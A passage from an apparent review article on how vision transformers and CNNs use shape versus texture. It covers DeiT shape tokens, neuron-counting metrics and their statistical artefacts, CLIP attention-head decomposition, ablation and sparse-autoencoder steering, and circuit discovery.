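| DeiT-T with both tokens, shape token | 63.4% | 44% |
| DeiT-S, stylized images only, class token | 52.5% | 93% |
| DeiT-S with both tokens, class token | 75.3% | 39% |
| DeiT-S with both tokens, shape token | 67.7% | 47% |

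The experiment shows that the same patch tokens can produce two predictions that rely on shape and texture to different degrees. Shape bias therefore depends partly on how a network uses its features, and two networks with similar features could differ in shape bias because their classifiers weight those features differently.

The effect was modest, however. In DeiT-S, the shape token's shape bias was only 8 points higher than the class token's and far below the 81% of a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images. The shape token was also less accurate. Without separate counts of shape and texture answers, we can't tell whether its higher bias came from recognising shapes better or textures worse.

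Naseer and colleagues also found that the two tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.35 in DeiT-T and 0.68 in DeiT-S, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. The class token and the ordinary distillation token of a DeiT had similarities of 0.96 and 0.94. The researchers conclude that the two tokens model distinct features. But the gap in shape bias between the tokens was almost the same in DeiT-T (9 points) as in DeiT-S (8), even though the tokens were much less alike in DeiT-T, so low similarity is a poor guide to how differently they use shape.

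The extra token and its teacher created this separation, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary ViT keeps shape and texture apart. Naseer and colleagues say CNNs can't easily separate the two, but Hermann and colleagues got separate shape and texture answers from a ResNet-50 by training two linear classifiers on its features. The ViT adds a token that can collect its own information in every layer instead of only at the end.

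The shape token found objects about as well as the class token. On a test of how well each token picks out the object's region, where 100 is a perfect overlap, the shape token of DeiT-S scored 42.4 and the class token 42.0. An ordinary DeiT-S, without the extra training, scored 29.2. The extra training improved both tokens about equally, although their shape biases differed.

### Counting shape and texture neurons

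*Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) estimates how many neurons in the layer just before the classifier represent shape and how many represent texture, for 624 CNNs and transformers trained on ImageNet. It uses a method that Md Amirul Islam and colleagues had applied to a few CNNs in 2021.

The method starts with photographs repainted in several textures. One set of picture pairs shares the photograph but not the texture, and another shares the texture but not the photograph. For each neuron, the method correlates the responses to the two members of a pair across many pairs. It then averages over neurons, which gives $\rho_s$ for pairs with the same shape and $\rho_t$ for pairs with the same texture. A third "residual" value, for everything else, is always 1. With $N$ neurons in the layer, the estimated number of shape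 neurons is

$$n_s=N\,\frac{e^{\rho_s}}{e^{\rho_s}+e^{\rho_t}+e^{1}},$$

and the number of texture neurons has $e^{\rho_t}$ on top instead. If $\rho_s=0.2$ and $\rho_t=0.3$ in a layer of 2,048 neurons, the formula gives 473 shape neurons, 523 texture neurons and 1,052 others. These numbers are shares of the layer, and no one can point to the 473 neurons in question.

Shape neurons made up about 18% to 27% of the layer across the 624 networks, and texture neurons about 21% to 32%. The two percentages were strongly anti-correlated ($r=-0.91$), with a slope of about −1. Oliveira and colleagues infer that shape and texture compete, and that better networks replace texture features with shape features.

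Much of this trade-off follows from the calculation. Each test picture combines one photograph with one texture, so a neuron's responses can vary because of the photograph ($V_s$), the texture ($V_t$) or particular combinations of the two ($V_{st}$). If the textures are assigned at random, then

$$\rho_s=\frac{V_s}{V_s+V_t+V_{st}},\qquad \rho_t=\frac{V_t}{V_s+V_t+V_{st}},$$

and the two can't add up to more than 1. Take a neuron with $V_s=V_t=1$ and $V_{st}=0$, so that both correlations are 0.5. If its response to texture grows until $V_t=3$, its shape correlation falls to 0.25, although it responds to shape exactly as before. A fall in the number of "shape neurons" therefore needn't mean that a network has lost any information about shape.

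The formula also hides extreme cases. If a layer responded only to texture ($\rho_s=0$ and $\rho_t=1$), the formula would still assign 15.5% of its neurons, or 318 out of 2,048, to shape.

The balance between the two counts is more informative than either count alone. The number of shape neurons as a fraction of all shape and texture neurons had a correlation of 0.66 with shape bias on the cue-conflict images, which are a different set from the images used to count the neurons. What varies most in the last layer is therefore related to how a network answers, but it accounts for only 44% of the variance in shape bias. These results pool CNNs with transformers, so they don't show whether the two families differ in their counts.

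Examining neurons one at a time can also miss a separation between shape and texture. Suppose two neurons respond with $s+t$ and $s-t$, where $s$ depends only on shape and $t$ only on texture. Both neurons mix the two cues equally, but the sum of their responses is $2s$ and the difference is $2t$. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such combinations in pretrained vision models. They trained a linear map to send a picture's content to one group of coordinates and its style to another. The training pictures were repainted scenes, and each shared its content with 99 others and its style with another 99.

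Saha and colleagues report that content and style separate even though the same neurons carry both. Their "content" includes the object's identity and the layout of the scene as well as shape. Their methods section describes a test on vision models that searched each group of coordinates for a picture's nearest neighbours and counted how many matched in content or style. This test shows that the cues can be decoded separately. In small recurrent networks, they went further by switching off one group of coordinates and checking which task failed.

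### Attention heads with names

Attention heads are the most natural components to examine in a ViT. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, gave names to heads in the ViT version of CLIP. Because each layer adds its output to a running total, the final image vector is a sum of contributions. Leaving out a normalisation step,

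$$M(I)=P\,z^{0}_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l,h}c_{l,h}+\sum_{l}m_l .$$

Here $z^{0}_{\text{cls}}$ is the initial class token, $P$ maps into the space shared by CLIP's images and captions, $c_{l,h}$ is the contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ is the contribution of that layer's per-token network. Each $c_{l,h}$ lies in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so a researcher can compare it with the vector for a phrase such as "an oval".

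An algorithm called TextSpan describes each head using a pool of 3,498 descriptions that the team generated with ChatGPT. It finds the description along which a head's output varies most from image to image, removes that direction and repeats the search. For head 1 of layer 22 in CLIP's ViT-L, the top descriptions included a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval, so the team named it a shape head. They named head 12 of layer 23 a texture head because its descriptions included woven baskets, houndstooth and quilted fabric. Head 11 of layer 22 dealt with colours.

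These names don't correspond closely to the shape and texture cues in a cue-conflict image. A head that distinguishes triangles from ovals may contribute nothing to recognising the outline of a cat. The same layer also has a head for animals, which could respond to a cat's ears, its fur or both. Gandelsman and colleagues add that many heads have no clear role, and that some may have a role only in combination with others.

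Mean-ablation tests whether attention heads matter by replacing a component's contribution with its average over many images. Replacing the direct contributions of all the per-token networks this way reduced ViT-L's ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Most of the direct effect came from the last four attention layers. But the ablation replaces only what a component adds directly to the final vector. Later layers still receive the component's normal output, so middle layers could compute an object's shape and pass it on to the late heads without showing any direct effect.

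The team did show that CLIP uses the heads named for location. In the Waterbirds test, birds appear against land or water backgrounds that can mislead the classifier. Ablating the location heads raised ViT-L's accuracy on the hardest group of pictures from 47.7% to 72.9%, while ablating ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts. This is good evidence that the location heads carry information about the misleading background. The paper does not report the equivalent test for shape and texture, which would be to ablate the shape head and the texture head in turn and count shape and texture answers on cue-conflict images.

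CLIP models are also of little use for studying why ViTs use shape more. Vishniakov and colleagues found only a marginal gap in shape bias between a ViT and a ConvNeXt both trained with CLIP.

In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) extended the approach to DeiT, DINO, DINOv2, Swin and MaxViT, a transformer that also contains convolutions. These networks have no text encoder, so they learned a map from each component's output into CLIP's space. They kept the maps close to rotations so that each component's main feature would stay the same. They then scored each component for features such as shape, texture and pattern.

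The researchers found that several components usually encoded the same feature, and that in Swin and MaxViT, individual components often didn't respond strongly to any feature. Features were spread across components most widely in networks trained on ImageNet. When the researchers ablated layers from the last one backwards, CLIP and DINOv2 soon lost all their accuracy, while the ImageNet-trained networks lost theirs only after more than half their layers were removed. So a search for a single "shape head" in DeiT may fail even if DeiT relies heavily on shape.

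The labels are also approximate. For DeiT, the team could check them against descriptions based on the network's own class vectors, and on average only 18.5% of the descriptions matched exactly. The retrieval examples depend less on the maps, which the team used only to select components. Given a handbag with a leopard print, the "pattern" components of one network retrieved leopards, so they responded to the surface even when the object's shape was completely different.

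### Editing heads and features

*Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (Arnold and Gröbner, 2026) comes closest to editing shape processing. It studies BEiT, a ViT that learns to fill in hidden patches by choosing from a fixed set of visual codes. Arnold and Gröbner showed BEiT dart shapes, which are triangles with a notch in one side, and hid the notch. BEiT usually filled it in to make a solid triangle, a convex shape, even though the visible edges suggested a concave one.

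To find the source, they measured how much each head's output favoured the codes for a filled notch over those for an open one. Most early heads showed almost no difference, but head 9 in the first layer slightly favoured filling. Multiplying that head's output by 0.3 moved BEiT's predictions towards the open notch, and in examples BEiT then drew the dart correctly.

This is causal evidence that one head affects how a ViT completes a shape, but it doesn't show that the head computes convexity. Every later layer depends on the first, so weakening a head there may disturb many processes. A fair control would weaken other first-layer heads by the same amount. The task also has no texture or object classes, so the result isn't evidence about shape bias.

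Other researchers edit features instead of heads. A sparse autoencoder represents each patch's activations in a layer as a combination of a few features from a large set. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes autoencoders trained on ViT patch tokens, which let researchers change a feature and observe the effect. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found that they could steer CLIP's output with 10% to 15% of the features. Suppressing selected features improved results on Waterbirds, on a set of celebrity faces and on images in which written words mislead the network. The best results came from the middle layers.

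*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) describes ablating each of the 144 heads in a CLIP ViT-B separately. Removing a single head improved image retrieval by up to 1.2%. Removing a head can therefore help for reasons unrelated to any role assigned to it, so a change in shape bias after one ablation would be little evidence that the head holds shape information without the results for other heads.

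As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a study in which they ablate or edit attention heads or sparse-autoencoder features and then measure shape bias. The nearest result comes from Doshi and colleagues, who found that shape bias rose when they let only the most active units in each layer pass on their output. That change affects the whole network, so it doesn't identify which parts carry shape information.

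### The search for a circuit

A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for a particular behaviour. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, define it as a set of connections $E_C$ chosen from all the connections $E$ between a ViT's heads and per-token networks. The circuit is faithful if the network performs nearly as well with those connections alone:

$$\mathcal M(E)-\mathcal M(E_C)\le\varepsilon ,$$

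where $\mathcal M$ measures performance, such as accuracy on one class, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance.

To find a circuit for "zebra", Żukowska and colleagues run the network on a photograph of a zebra and on a copy in which an image-editing model has replaced the animal with plausible background. Then, one connection at a time, they replace the signal from the original photograph with the signal from the edited copy. If the score for "zebra" hardly changes, they leave that connection out of the circuit. They report faithful circuits in a ViT-B and in CLIP with up to ten times fewer connections than those from earlier methods.

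The edited copy lacks both the zebra's stripes and its horse-like outline, so the zebra circuit includes connections that carry either cue and doesn't show which one the network recognises. The same method could separate the cues with different pairs of images. If both images had zebra stripes but only one had a zebra's outline, the search would find the connections that carry shape. A second search, with the outline fixed and the texture changed, would find those that carry texture.

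No one has found a circuit that explains why ViTs and CNNs differ in their use of shape and texture. An explanation would require both a shape circuit in a ViT and the corresponding circuit in a CNN with matched training. Most work on CNNs describes circuits as groups of neurons or channels, while the circuits of Żukowska and colleagues consist of connections between attention heads and per-token networks. Researchers would first need to describe both kinds of network using comparable parts.
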